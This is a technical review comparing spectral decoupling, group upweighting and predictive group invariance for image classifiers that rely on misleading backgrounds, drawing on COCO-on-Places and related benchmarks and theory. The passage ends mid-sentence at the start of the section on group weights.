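# Spectral decoupling, group upweighting and predictive group invariance compared on images with shifted backgrounds

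## The problem and the benchmarks

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as boat, dog or train. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on thousands of photographs labeled with the correct class, adjusting the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Boats often appear with beaches and birds with trees, so the background can predict the label almost as well as the object does. A network trained on such photographs often relies on the background and fails when a boat appears in front of a canyon. Researchers call the link between background and label a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training photographs but is not part of what makes something a boat.

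Several changes to training aim to prevent this. Spectral decoupling penalises large raw class scores. Group upweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of object and background. Predictive group invariance pushes the network towards the same average prediction for a class on common and on rare backgrounds. Most of the evidence on how these three methods compare comes from two studies. *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) proposed predictive group invariance and introduced the main benchmark, COCO-on-Places. *OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) tested all three methods on that benchmark with two network architectures.

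### What ordinary training rewards

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The first turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $f_\theta(x)$. The second multiplies the features by a matrix of weights $w$ and returns one raw score per class. These raw scores, $z = w^\top f_\theta(x)$, are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

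The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to one, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training set. This is ordinary training, and it is the baseline for the rest of this report.

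Suppose every boat in the training images sits on a beach. A network that detects beaches can then reach the same average loss as one that detects hulls, and training tends to find whichever feature is easier to learn, often a colour or a texture. Ahmed and colleagues do not count this as an error in itself. They argue that if all chairs are red, redness is a reasonable rule for recognising chairs. But if a few chairs are not red and every chair has a back and legs, a rule based on backs and legs covers all the chairs, while redness covers only most of them.

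Those few odd chairs are a minority group. In the image benchmarks, the majority group consists of the training images whose background follows the dominant pairing (boats on beaches), and the minority group consists of the rest. For example, suppose there are nine classes of equal size, with 80% of the images on their class's own scene and 20% on scenes that all the classes share. A rule that uses only the background can bring the loss on the majority group down to zero. On the minority group, the best it can do is give each class a probability of 1/9, for a loss of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ per image. Its average loss therefore cannot fall below about $0.2 \times 2.20 = 0.44$ (computed). A rule that uses the object can achieve a lower loss, so ERM now favors learning the object.

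Unfortunately, a mixed rule can also bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Under this rule, a beach adds to the boat logit when present, and the model relies on the hull in all other images. ERM does not penalize the beach's contribution if some boats in the training set appear without beaches but every beach appears with a boat.

The cross-entropy loss makes something like the mixed rule quite likely. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$, so an image that the network already classifies correctly with confidence hardly changes the parameters. Suppose a beach alone adds 5 to the boat logit while the other eight logits stay at zero. The boat's probability is then 0.95 and the derivative is −0.05. For a boat in front of a lighthouse, with all nine logits at zero, the derivative is −0.89. So once the network can classify most boats by their background,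 those boats contribute very little to learning what a hull looks like, and the gradient comes mainly from the minority group. A large network can also lower the loss on a small minority group by memorising the individual images, which doesn't help it classify new ones.

Ahmed and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes models that use the mixed rule from models that ignore the background. They used Coloured MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits. Each digit from 1 to 9 had its own colour in 80% of its training images; the 1s, for example, were dark green and the 3s red. They left the zeros out of training for a reason explained below. In the regular version, each of the remaining 20% of images had one of ten other colours, all at least 50 units away from the nine digit colours in RGB space. In an altered version, the remaining 20% had the colours of other digits, so some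 3s were dark green.

A network trained with ERM on the regular version scored 99.60% on test digits that followed the training colour scheme and 38.72% when each test digit had some other digit's colour. A network trained on the altered version scored 98.67% and 97.56%. ERM alone almost solved the problem once the training set contained a few digits in each other's colours, and accuracy on familiar images fell by less than one point. The minority group helps far more when it contains direct counterexamples to the background rule.

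The network scored 99.60% on a test set where one digit in five has a minority colour, so it must have got at least 98% of those digits right (computed). Their colours carry no information about the digit, so the network could recognise digits by shape. Yet it scored only 53.26% on digits in colours that were absent from training. It seems to have learned to disregard ten particular colours, not colour in general.

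### Who supplies the group labels

Unlike spectral decoupling in its basic form, group upweighting and predictive group invariance require a group label for each training image. Oracle groups are known from the construction of the dataset. For example, whoever pasted a boat onto a beach knows that the image belongs to the majority group. For photographs from the wild, Shrestha and colleagues point out that having labels for every relevant subgroup is often impractical. Researchers can instead use inferred groups, which they estimate from the behaviour of a partly trained network.

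Ahmed and colleagues infer groups with environment inference for invariant learning, a technique by Creager and colleagues. They pause ERM training after one epoch (one pass through the training set), when the network depends heavily on the easy feature. For each class, a small second network then divides the images into two sets to maximise a penalty from invariant risk minimisation, an earlier method for learning stable features. The penalty is large when rescaling the logits would reduce the loss within each set, which happens when the feature the network relies on most predicts the class better in one set than in the other. Dividing the images by background creates this difference, so the two sets should resemble the majority and minority groups.

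The inferred groups agreed with the true ones for 97.26% of images on Coloured MNIST and 98.22% on a dataset of objects on plain colours, but only 80.43% on COCO-on-Places. On an 80/20 split, putting every image into the majority group would score almost as well, at 80%, provided the accuracy counts all images equally. The inferred groups do carry some information, since Ahmed and colleagues found in preliminary tests that random divisions led to much worse results. But if a method does poorly with inferred groups on COCO-on-Places, the cause may be inaccurate group labels rather than a flaw in the method.

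Shrestha and colleagues use oracle groups wherever they exist. Otherwise, they borrow a simpler procedure from Just Train Twice. They train by ERM for one epoch, then treat the 20% of images with the highest loss as the minority group.

### COCO-on-Places

The benchmark is named after its two sources: COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlines drawn around the objects, and Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. Ahmed and colleagues cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto scenes from Places. They took only the largest object of each kind in a photograph, and only if it covered at least 10,000 pixels. They then shrank the finished images to 64×64 pixels, a size at which even a person can find a dog on a staircase hard to recognise.

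There are nine classes with 800 training images each, or 7,200 in total. Within each class, 80% of the images (640, computed) show the object on the scene that belongs to its class:

| Class | Majority scene |
|---|---|
| Boat | Beach |
| Airplane | Canyon |
| Truck | Building facade |
| Dog | Staircase |
| Zebra | Sand desert |
| Horse | Crevasse |
| Bird | Bamboo forest |
| Train | Broadleaf forest |
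| Bus | Ball pit |

Some of these pairs are natural and some are absurd. The chosen scenes have an obvious and distinct colour or texture, which makes them easy for a network to pick up.

The remaining 160 images per class form the minority group and are set against kasbahs, lighthouses, pagodas and rock arches. All nine classes share these four scene types, none of which is the majority scene of any class. COCO-on-Places therefore resembles the regular version of Coloured MNIST, not the altered one. The training set contains boats at lighthouses, but never a boat in a canyon or a zebra on a beach. This matters for interpreting the results because the counterexamples that let ERM succeed on the altered digits are missing here by design.

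Three more scene types (oast houses, orchards and viaducts) appear only in validation images, which researchers use to choose a method's settings. Another three (water towers, waterfalls and zen gardens) appear only in test images. The validation and test sets have 100 images per class. Ahmed and colleagues also published the code that builds the datasets from COCO and Places.

### The test sets, with one boat

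To define the test sets, Ahmed and colleagues write an image as $x = C(h_s, h_n)$, where $C$ combines the semantic part $h_s$ (whatever makes the object a boat, for example) with the non-semantic part $h_n$ (the background). In the training set the two parts are correlated, so the distribution of backgrounds for class $y$, $p(h_n \mid y)$, differs from the overall distribution, $p(h_n)$. The test sets differ in how they sample the two parts.

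| Test set | Object | Background | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n \mid y)$ | Boat on a beach |
| Recombined backgrounds | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n \mid y')$, where $y' \neq y$ | Boat in a canyon |
| Unseen backgrounds | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \not\sim p(h_n)$ | Boat at a waterfall |
| Anomaly detection | $h_s \not\sim p(h_s)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n)$ | Motorcycle on a beach |

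The symbol $\not\sim$ means that the sample comes from outside the range of the training distribution. In in-distribution images, a boat is on a beach four times out of five and otherwise at a kasbah, lighthouse, pagoda or rock arch. In recombined images, it appears on the majority scene of some other class, such as a canyon or a ball pit. Ahmed and colleagues call the shift systematic when backgrounds are recombined and non-systematic when they are unseen, while Shrestha and colleagues call the recombined set "seen, but non-spurious".

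In anomaly detection, the network has no correct answer to give. The nine classes do not include motorcycles, so a good network should have low confidence in whatever class it picks for one, even if the background is familiar. (In Coloured MNIST, the zeros are the anomalies.) The measure is average precision, which is higher when the motorcycles are nearer the front of a ranking of all the images from least to most confident.

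The two studies use different normal images for this task. Ahmed and colleagues mix 100 motorcycles on majority scenes with the 900 images on unseen backgrounds, so the network has to be more confident about a boat at a waterfall than about a motorcycle on a beach. A random ranking would score about 10% (computed), and ERM did no better than chance, at 9.21%. Shrestha and colleagues compare the motorcycles with in-distribution images instead, which is easier because a network that depends on beaches will be confident about a boat on a beach. ERM scored 20.1% there, but they also used a different network, so the two scores should not be compared directly.

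### How badly ERM does

Shrestha and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on COCO-on-Places with ERM. Averaged over five runs, it scored 84.9% in-distribution, 53.2% on unseen backgrounds and 35.6% on recombined backgrounds, which belong to other classes. By subtraction, the score falls 31.7 percentage points on unseen backgrounds and 49.3 on recombined ones.

A classifier that ignored the object would score 82.2% in-distribution, because it would get all the majority images right and one in nine of the minority images. On unseen backgrounds it would be guessing and score 11.1%, and on recombined backgrounds it would always be wrong. The last row of the table gives these computed figures for comparison with the ERM scores.

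| Dataset and network | In-distribution | Unseen | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-on-Places, ResNet-18 (Shrestha and colleagues) | 84.9% | 53.2% | 35.6% |
| COCO-on-Places, Wide ResNet (Ahmed and colleagues) | 81.06% | 45.25% | 29.18% |
| COCO-on-Colours, Wide ResNet (Ahmed and colleagues) | 90.57% | 26.81% | 1.10% |
| Background alone (computed) | 82.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

The in-distribution column is almost useless for telling whether a network recognises objects. ResNet-18 scores 2.7 points (computed) above the imaginary background classifier, and the wider network of Ahmed and colleagues scores slightly below it. Only the other two columns show that both networks learned a fair amount about the objects.

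COCO-on-Colours, in the third row, uses the same cut-out objects as COCO-on-Places but puts them on plain colours, with the colour scheme of Coloured MNIST and the same 80/20 split. Ahmed and colleagues describe it as their most extreme dataset because the background (one flat colour) is so much easier to learn than the object (a photograph of a horse, for example). The score on recombined backgrounds is 1.10%, whereas random guessing would get 11.1%. A network can score that far below chance only if the background is leading it to the wrong answer.

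This is also why recombined backgrounds are harder than unseen ones. In a hypothetical example of the mixed rule, a hull adds 3 to the boat logit and a majority scene adds 5 to the logit of its own class. On a beach, the boat logit is 8 and the network is right. At a waterfall, the scene adds roughly nothing, so the boat logit is 3, the others are near zero, and the network is still right. In a canyon, the boat logit is 3 but the scene raises the airplane logit to 5, so the network predicts "airplane". An unseen background removes the scene's support for the right class, whereas a recombined one also adds evidence for a wrong class. Real networks do not add up object and scene this neatly, and a new scene may resemble an old one (a zen garden has some sand in it), but the scores are in the order this example would predict.

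Recombined backgrounds are a harder test than unseen ones only when the training set has no examples of them. On the altered version of Coloured MNIST, where the minority digits in the training set had each other's colours, ERM did better on recombined colours (97.56%) than on unseen ones (85.05%).

### Biased MNIST and Biased Action Recognition

All the datasets so far have one misleading factor. Biased MNIST has several at once. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan introduced it in an earlier paper, *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021). Each image is a grid of cells with a digit in it, and the task is to name the digit. The original version has a 3×3 grid and seven misleading factors, each of which takes the value paired with the digit in 70% of training images by default. The version in *OccamNets* has 160×160-pixel images, a 5×5 grid and six factors: the size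 of the digit, its colour, the background texture, the colour of that texture, the letters in the image, and the colour of those letters. The bias is stronger in this version, with each factor matching the digit in 95% of the 50,000 training images.

The factors vary separately, so a 1 in its usual red may come with an unusual letter. If they are fully independent, about 74% of the training images have the digit's usual value for all six factors, and the expected number with none is far below one (computed), so a network can nearly always find a misleading cue to use. But when a digit departs from its usual value, it takes one typical of another digit, which makes these minority images the useful, recombined kind that COCO-on-Places lacks. In the test set every factor is unrelated to the digit, and random guessing would score 10%. Shrestha and colleagues report that ERM on ResNet-18 scored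 36.8%. Digit size reduced accuracy the most, from 87.2% on test digits of the usual size for their class to 31.3% on the others.

In Biased MNIST, an oracle group consists of images that share the same digit and the same value for each of the six factors. This produces a very large number of groups, many of them tiny, which methods that adjust the weight of each group must handle.

Biased Action Recognition (BAR), introduced by Nam and colleagues in *Learning from Failure* (2020), uses real photographs instead of composites. Its six classes are climbing, diving, fishing, racing, throwing and vaulting. It has 1,941 training images and 654 test images, counts also given in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022). The training images show each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show it in other settings, such as climbing on snowy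 slopes. The backgrounds are unlabelled, so there are no oracle groups.

BAR also has no minority images in its training set, which makes it a strange test of the methods here. Teney and colleagues point out in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) that the same photographs and labels could equally define a task of recognising places. Nothing in the training data favours the climber over the rock, so any preference for the climber has to come from elsewhere, such as the architecture or earlier training on other images. When Shrestha and colleagues infer groups for BAR, the 20% of images with the highest loss are just difficult photographs, and a method that gives them special treatment is not correcting for background as it would on COCO-on-Places.

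Earlier training matters on a dataset this small. Shrestha and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and ERM then reached 51.3% on BAR. Without that step, scores were 15 to 20 points lower. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports results on modified versions of BAR in which 1% or 5% of the training images break the usual pairing. Ordinary training scored 68.00% on the 1% version, so readers need to know which version of the training set was used to interpret a BAR score.

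## How spectral decoupling works

Spectral decoupling adds a single term to the training loss, a penalty on the squared size of the logits, which takes about one line of code. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues proposed it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2021. Researchers have offered two explanations for why small logits should help with misleading backgrounds, one based on gradients and the other on margins.

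### Gradient starvation

Two classes are enough to show the problem. Give boats the label $y = +1$ and airplanes the label $y = -1$, and let the network return a single logit $\hat y$, positive for "boat" and negative for "airplane". The product $m = y\hat y$ is the margin. It is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its derivative with respect to the margin is $-\alpha$, where

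$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

This $\alpha$ is also the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. By the chain rule, the gradient of an image's loss with respect to any parameter is proportional to $\alpha$, whether that parameter helps to detect beaches or hulls.

Beaches are easier to learn than hulls, so the margins on images of boats at beaches grow before the network has learned much about hulls. As these margins grow, $\alpha$ approaches zero and the images contribute less and less to learning the hull, an effect called gradient starvation. The earlier example of a beach that adds 5 to the boat logit is a case of this.

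*Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), a paper on classifying pathology slides, contains a short proof for a logit that is the sum of two parts, $f = f_1 + f_2$. If $f_1$ captures the easy feature and $f_2$ the harder one, the gradient for the parameters $\theta_2$ of the harder part obeys

$$\|\nabla_{\theta_2} \mathcal{L}\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p - Y)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{\theta_2} f_2\|^2}$$

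where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability and $Y$ is the correct answer, 0 or 1. The factor with $\hat p - Y$ is the error that remains once the network has used the easy feature. As it approaches zero, so does the gradient for $f_2$. The average runs over all the images, so a minority group keeps the error up until the network fits those images too. The paper presents this as a modest result and not as a general theory. Its own remedy is to freeze the easy part, so that the error it leaves stays available for the other part to learn from.

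### The definition and the theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues make the idea precise for a linearised network. In a very wide network, training moves each parameter so little that the logits are almost a linear function of the parameters, $\hat y = \Phi_0 \theta$. Each row of $\Phi_0$ belongs to one training image and lists the derivatives of its logit with respect to every parameter at the start of training. They multiply each row by the image's label (the diagonal matrix $Y$ does this) and apply a singular value decomposition:

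$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^\top$$

Each row of $V^\top$ is a direction in parameter space, which the paper calls a feature. The singular value $s_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, or how far the logits move when the parameters move along that direction. The entry $U_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in image $i$. The network's responses to the features are $z = U^\top Y \hat y = S V^\top \theta$.

Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

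$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0$$

where $z_j^*$ is the response to feature $j$ at the end of training. In other words, if feature $i$ were stronger, the trained network would respond less to feature $j$.

Their Theorem 2 proves that this happens in a small case: a linearised network, a binary task, cross-entropy loss with weight decay (a standard penalty on the squared size of the parameters), and two features that overlap according to

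$$U = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{1-\delta^2} & -\delta \\ \delta & \sqrt{1-\delta^2} \end{pmatrix}$$

If $\delta = 0$, each feature occurs in only one of the two examples and neither affects the other. The proof assumes $\delta$ is small and positive, drops the higher-order terms, and shows that $dz_2^*/ds_1^2 < 0$ whenever $s_1^2 > s_2^2$, so the stronger feature starves the weaker one. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to each pair in a larger set of features, but the theorem covers only two. They also checked a case with more overlap ($\delta = 0.6$) numerically. With $s_2$ fixed at 2, raising $s_1$ from 2 to 6 increased the response to feature 1 and reduced the response to feature 2.

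The features in the theorem are singular directions, and there is no guarantee that one corresponds to "beach" and another to "hull". The definition also compares finished networks rather than describing what happens during training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show the gradients shrinking from one iteration to the next. It nonetheless applies the idea to the frequencies in an image, arguing that once a network starts to learn from a few low-frequency components, their gradients starve those of the high-frequency ones.

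### Removing the coupling

The derivation starts from ordinary training with weight decay:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \log(1 + e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite the loss on each image as a maximum over a new variable:

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[H(\alpha) - \alpha m\right], \qquad H(\alpha) = -\alpha\log\alpha - (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)$$

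The maximum is at $\alpha = 1/(1+e^m)$, so this is the same $\alpha$ as before. The expression in brackets is linear in $m$, which makes it possible to solve for the best parameters exactly, given the $\alpha$ of every image: $\theta^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Phi_0^\top Y \alpha$. Substituting this back leaves a problem in the $\alpha$'s alone, which is called the dual problem. Gradient ascent on it, with learning rate $\eta$, follows

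$$\dot\alpha = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,U S^2 U^\top \alpha\right)$$

The matrix $US^2U^\top$ is the coupling term. Its entry for two images measures how far a training step on one moves the margin of the other. The entry is large for two images of boats on beaches because they share a strong feature.

Spectral decoupling replaces the penalty on the parameters with one on the logits:

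$$\mathcal{L}_{SD}(\theta) = \sum_i \log(1 + e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat y\|^2$$

In the linearised network, $\|\hat y\|^2 = \|SV^\top\theta\|^2$, so the new penalty is heaviest along the strongest features. The best parameters become $\theta^* = \frac{1}{\lambda} V S^{-2} V^\top \Phi_0^\top Y\alpha$. The extra factor $S^{-2}$ cancels the $S^2$ in the coupling term, which leaves $US^2S^{-2}U^\top = UU^\top = I$, and therefore

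$$\dot\alpha = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\right)$$

The $\alpha$ of one image no longer depends on that of any other. This result requires $UU^\top = I$, which holds if the network has enough parameters to set every training logit independently. Unlike Theorem 2, it doesn't require a small $\delta$ or a limit of two features. Pezeshki and colleagues also caution that the dual problem has to match real training only at the end point, so the two may follow different paths.

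At the end point, $\dot\alpha$ is zero, so $\lambda m_i = \alpha_i = 1/(1 + e^{m_i})$ for every image $i$. This equation has only one solution, so all the training images end up with the same margin, $m^*$. In the linearised network, a least-squares fit with targets of $+m^*$ for boats and $-m^*$ for airplanes would end in the same place. This is consistent with the paper's conjecture that networks trained with squared error are more robust because they are not subject to gradient starvation.

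In *OccamNets*, Shrestha and colleagues kept weight decay at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for every method, including spectral decoupling, so they did not test the exact case in the theory, which has no weight decay. If weight decay of strength $\mu$ stays in the loss, the coupling matrix becomes $U D U^\top$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries $s_j^2/(\lambda s_j^2 + \mu)$. For features with $s_j^2$ far above $\mu/\lambda$, the entry is almost exactly $1/\lambda$, as in the theory. Weaker features have smaller entries, so the cancellation is incomplete.

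### Where the margin settles

For a single image, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$. Cross-entropy pushes the margin up with a gradient of $1/(1+e^m)$, and the penalty pushes it down with a gradient of $\lambda m$. The margin settles where the two are equal (all values computed):

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Margin | Probability of the correct class | Upward gradient from cross-entropy | Downward gradient from the penalty |
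|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.634 | 0.837 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.001 | 5.245 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With no penalty, the margin would keep growing and the gradient would fade to zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the cross-entropy gradient is still substantial when the margin settles, about 31 times as large as with $\lambda = 0.001$. But in both cases the penalty's gradient cancels it, so the net gradient is zero. An image that has reached its final margin therefore doesn't push the network to learn another feature, and the penalty cannot work simply by preserving a gradient on images the network already classifies correctly.

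The penalty grows as the network becomes more confident. Pezeshki and colleagues describe a network halfway through training that can reduce the loss on an image either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Becoming more confident in beaches also raises the logits of all the other beach images, and each increase adds to the penalty. Learning the hull instead avoids some of this added penalty.

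A model with two parameters shows how this could remove the background's effect. Suppose a boat on a beach has a margin of $h + b$, where $h$ comes from the hull and $b$ from the beach, and a boat at a lighthouse has a margin of $h$ alone. Under ERM, training always increases $b$, though more and more slowly. Under spectral decoupling, the lighthouse images pull $h$ up towards $m^*$, which raises the margin of the beach images above $m^*$, and the penalty then pushes $b$ back down. Training ends with $h = m^*$ and $b = 0$, so the beach has no effect on the answer.

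The two strengths in the table, 0.1 for majority images and 0.001 for minority images, are the ones that Shrestha and colleagues used with ResNet-18 on COCO-on-Places. With those settings, the model would end at $h \approx 5.2$ and $b \approx -3.6$ (computed), so a beach would count as evidence against a boat. A real network is unlikely to behave like this, because it can also fit the lighthouse images by memorising them. If the network reaches the required margin by using beaches on the majority images and memorised details on the minority images, every training image is at its final margin, but the network has learned nothing about hulls. The penalty depends only on the size of the logit, not on whether the logit comes from an object, a background or a memorised detail.

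### The original experiments

The simplest experiment uses two moons, a standard toy dataset in which each class forms a crescent of points on a plane. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two versions of it. In the first, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the second, they moved the points slightly so that a straight line just fits between the classes. The network then relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not change this, but spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary.

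They also trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The penalty barely affected accuracy on ordinary test images (92.9%, against 92.8% without it). It raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7% on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Larger values of $\lambda$ reduced ordinary accuracy, and they chose the value with the best average of the two scores.

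Their Coloured MNIST is not the version that Ahmed and colleagues used. It has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and two colours, red and green. The training data comes in two sets, in which the colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time. In the test set it matches only 10% of the time. A quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so a network that uses only shape can score at most 75%. Invariant risk minimisation and a related method, risk extrapolation, need the two training sets kept separate, whereas ERM and spectral decoupling used them as a single pool. The scores are averages over ten runs:

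| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Risk extrapolation | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Spectral decoupling gained 44.7 percentage points over ERM on the test set and lost 21.1 on the training set (both computed). Some loss was unavoidable, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The test score is optimistic, since Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test set, as is usual for this benchmark. They say the results should be read only as a test of how far the penalty can control which features a network learns. The tuned version switched the penalty on at step 450, when ordinary overfitting also began, so they suggest that the starting step may be chosen without the test set.

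They then checked whether the network had stopped using colour. On blank images that contained only the misleading colour, ERM and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, while invariant risk minimisation scored 49.6%, close to guessing. So the network trained with spectral decoupling had learned the colour rule just as the ERM network had, but it was less confident in its predictions. Their entropy, which is zero when a network is certain, was 0.41 on these images, against 0.00 for ERM. When the images also contained a digit, its shape usually outweighed the colour for the network trained with spectral decoupling, which scored 67.2%, against 23.9% for ERM.

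This is balanced learning. The network still uses the background, but it classifies an image correctly as long as the object outweighs the scene. In the earlier example of the mixed rule, a hull added 3 to the boat logit and a canyon added 5 to the airplane logit. If training reduced the canyon's contribution to 2, the network would recognise the boat. But if the penalty halved both numbers, to 1.5 and 2.5, the network would make the same mistake with less confidence. The right balance is also easier to learn on this version of Coloured MNIST because it has only two colours. Every training digit that breaks the pattern has the other class's colour, so the training set contains direct counterexamples, which COCO-on-Places lacks.

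The third test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men are the rarest group, with 1,387 of about 162,000 training images (0.85%). Pezeshki and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, and compared spectral decoupling with Learning from Failure and group DRO. Learning from Failure trains two networks at once. Group DRO keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, so it needs group labels.

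| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.61% | 40.35% |
| Spectral decoupling (modified) | 91.64% | 83.24% |
| Learning from Failure | not given | 81.24% |
| Group DRO | 91.76% | 87.78% |

Spectral decoupling more than doubled the worst-group score but lowered average accuracy by 2.97 points (computed). This result used a modified penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat y - \gamma\|^2$, which pulls the logits towards a target $\gamma$ instead of zero, with $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ tuned separately for each class. The values were $\lambda = 0.088$ and $\gamma = 0.44$ for one class, and $\lambda = 0.012$ and $\gamma = 2.5$ for the other. This version reportedly worked better than the original penalty on CelebA, where one class is more than five times as large as the other. Selecting the four values by worst-group performance required group labels for the images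 used in tuning, although the training loss needs none.

### The penalty as margin control

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain the same penalty without gradient starvation. They consider tasks in which the object fully determines the label, so ERM could reach zero loss without the background. They attribute ERM's use of the background to cross-entropy training, which leads towards the max-margin solution when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly. This solution has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1, and it may use a shortcut if that keeps the weights small.

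They demonstrate this on synthetic data in which each example is a list of 300 numbers. One is the label itself ($+1$ or $-1$), one is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. The shortcut is 10 times as large as the label, so a small weight on it produces a large margin. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so training had not got stuck. The model used the shortcut for the examples where it matched the label and fitted the rest from their noise, which is the linear equivalent of memorising them. They also prove (Theorem 1) that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the label feature if the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise dimensions,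 and the shortcut disagrees with the label in fewer than a tenth of the examples.

A shortcut raises the margin on some examples and lowers it on others, so a model can't rely on the shortcut if all the margins have to be equal. Puli and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that, when there are fewer dimensions than examples, the only linear model with equal positive margins on this data puts all its weight on the label feature. Spectral decoupling pushes the margins towards a single value, so they treat it as one of several kinds of margin control. They also tested three losses of their own that discourage large margins.

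They object to the original theory because it assumes that each feature belongs almost entirely to one example. Their synthetic data violates this assumption, yet spectral decoupling still works on it. The objection is valid for Theorem 2 of Pezeshki and colleagues. The derivation of the penalty does not use that assumption, but it does require enough parameters to set every logit independently, and a linear model with 300 weights cannot do this for 1,000 examples. Margin control therefore explains a case that gradient starvation does not. For networks with enough parameters, the decoupled equation also gives every image the same margin, so training ends at the same point under both accounts.

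Puli and colleagues then tested the penalty on CelebA, on Waterbirds (land and water birds on land or water backgrounds) and on CivilComments (toxic and non-toxic online comments). They compared it with ERM and Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to examples that an initial network finds difficult. The scores are worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Group labels used for tuning | ERM | Just Train Twice | Spectral decoupling |
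|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 71.7% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |

Spectral decoupling beat ERM in every row, by 7.1 to 12.8 points (computed), including the rows where the researchers had no group labels even for tuning. On Waterbirds, the dataset closest to this report's subject, the gain was nearly 10 points with or without those labels. However, these figures are averages of only two runs, and the penalty again had separate settings for each class.

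The ERM score on CelebA is far above the 40.35% in the original paper. Against this higher baseline, the gain from spectral decoupling falls from 42.9 points to 8.6 (computed). The comparison is rough because the two papers used different training settings. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could move ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They suggest that high values of both stop the margins from growing, much as the penalty does. If so, spectral decoupling would improve a well-tuned ERM baseline less than a poorly tuned one.

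The guarantee that equal margins remove the shortcut does not extend to large networks because, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge, a model with more parameters than examples can reach equal margins in many ways. Their evidence that the penalty still helps such models is experimental. ResNet-18 has about 12 million parameters and COCO-on-Places has 7,200 training images, so the network can give every image the same margin by using the beach for most boats and memorising the rest. Shrestha and colleagues found no improvement from spectral decoupling on recombined backgrounds with ResNet-18, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

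## How group upweighting works and why its effect can fade

Group upweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a weight that is larger for smaller groups. This is a form of importance weighting, which statisticians have long used to estimate an average over one population from a sample of another. Here the sample is a training set dominated by usual backgrounds, such as beaches behind boats, and the target is a population in which unusual backgrounds are equally common.

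### The weights

Shrestha and colleagues give each image in group $g$ the weight

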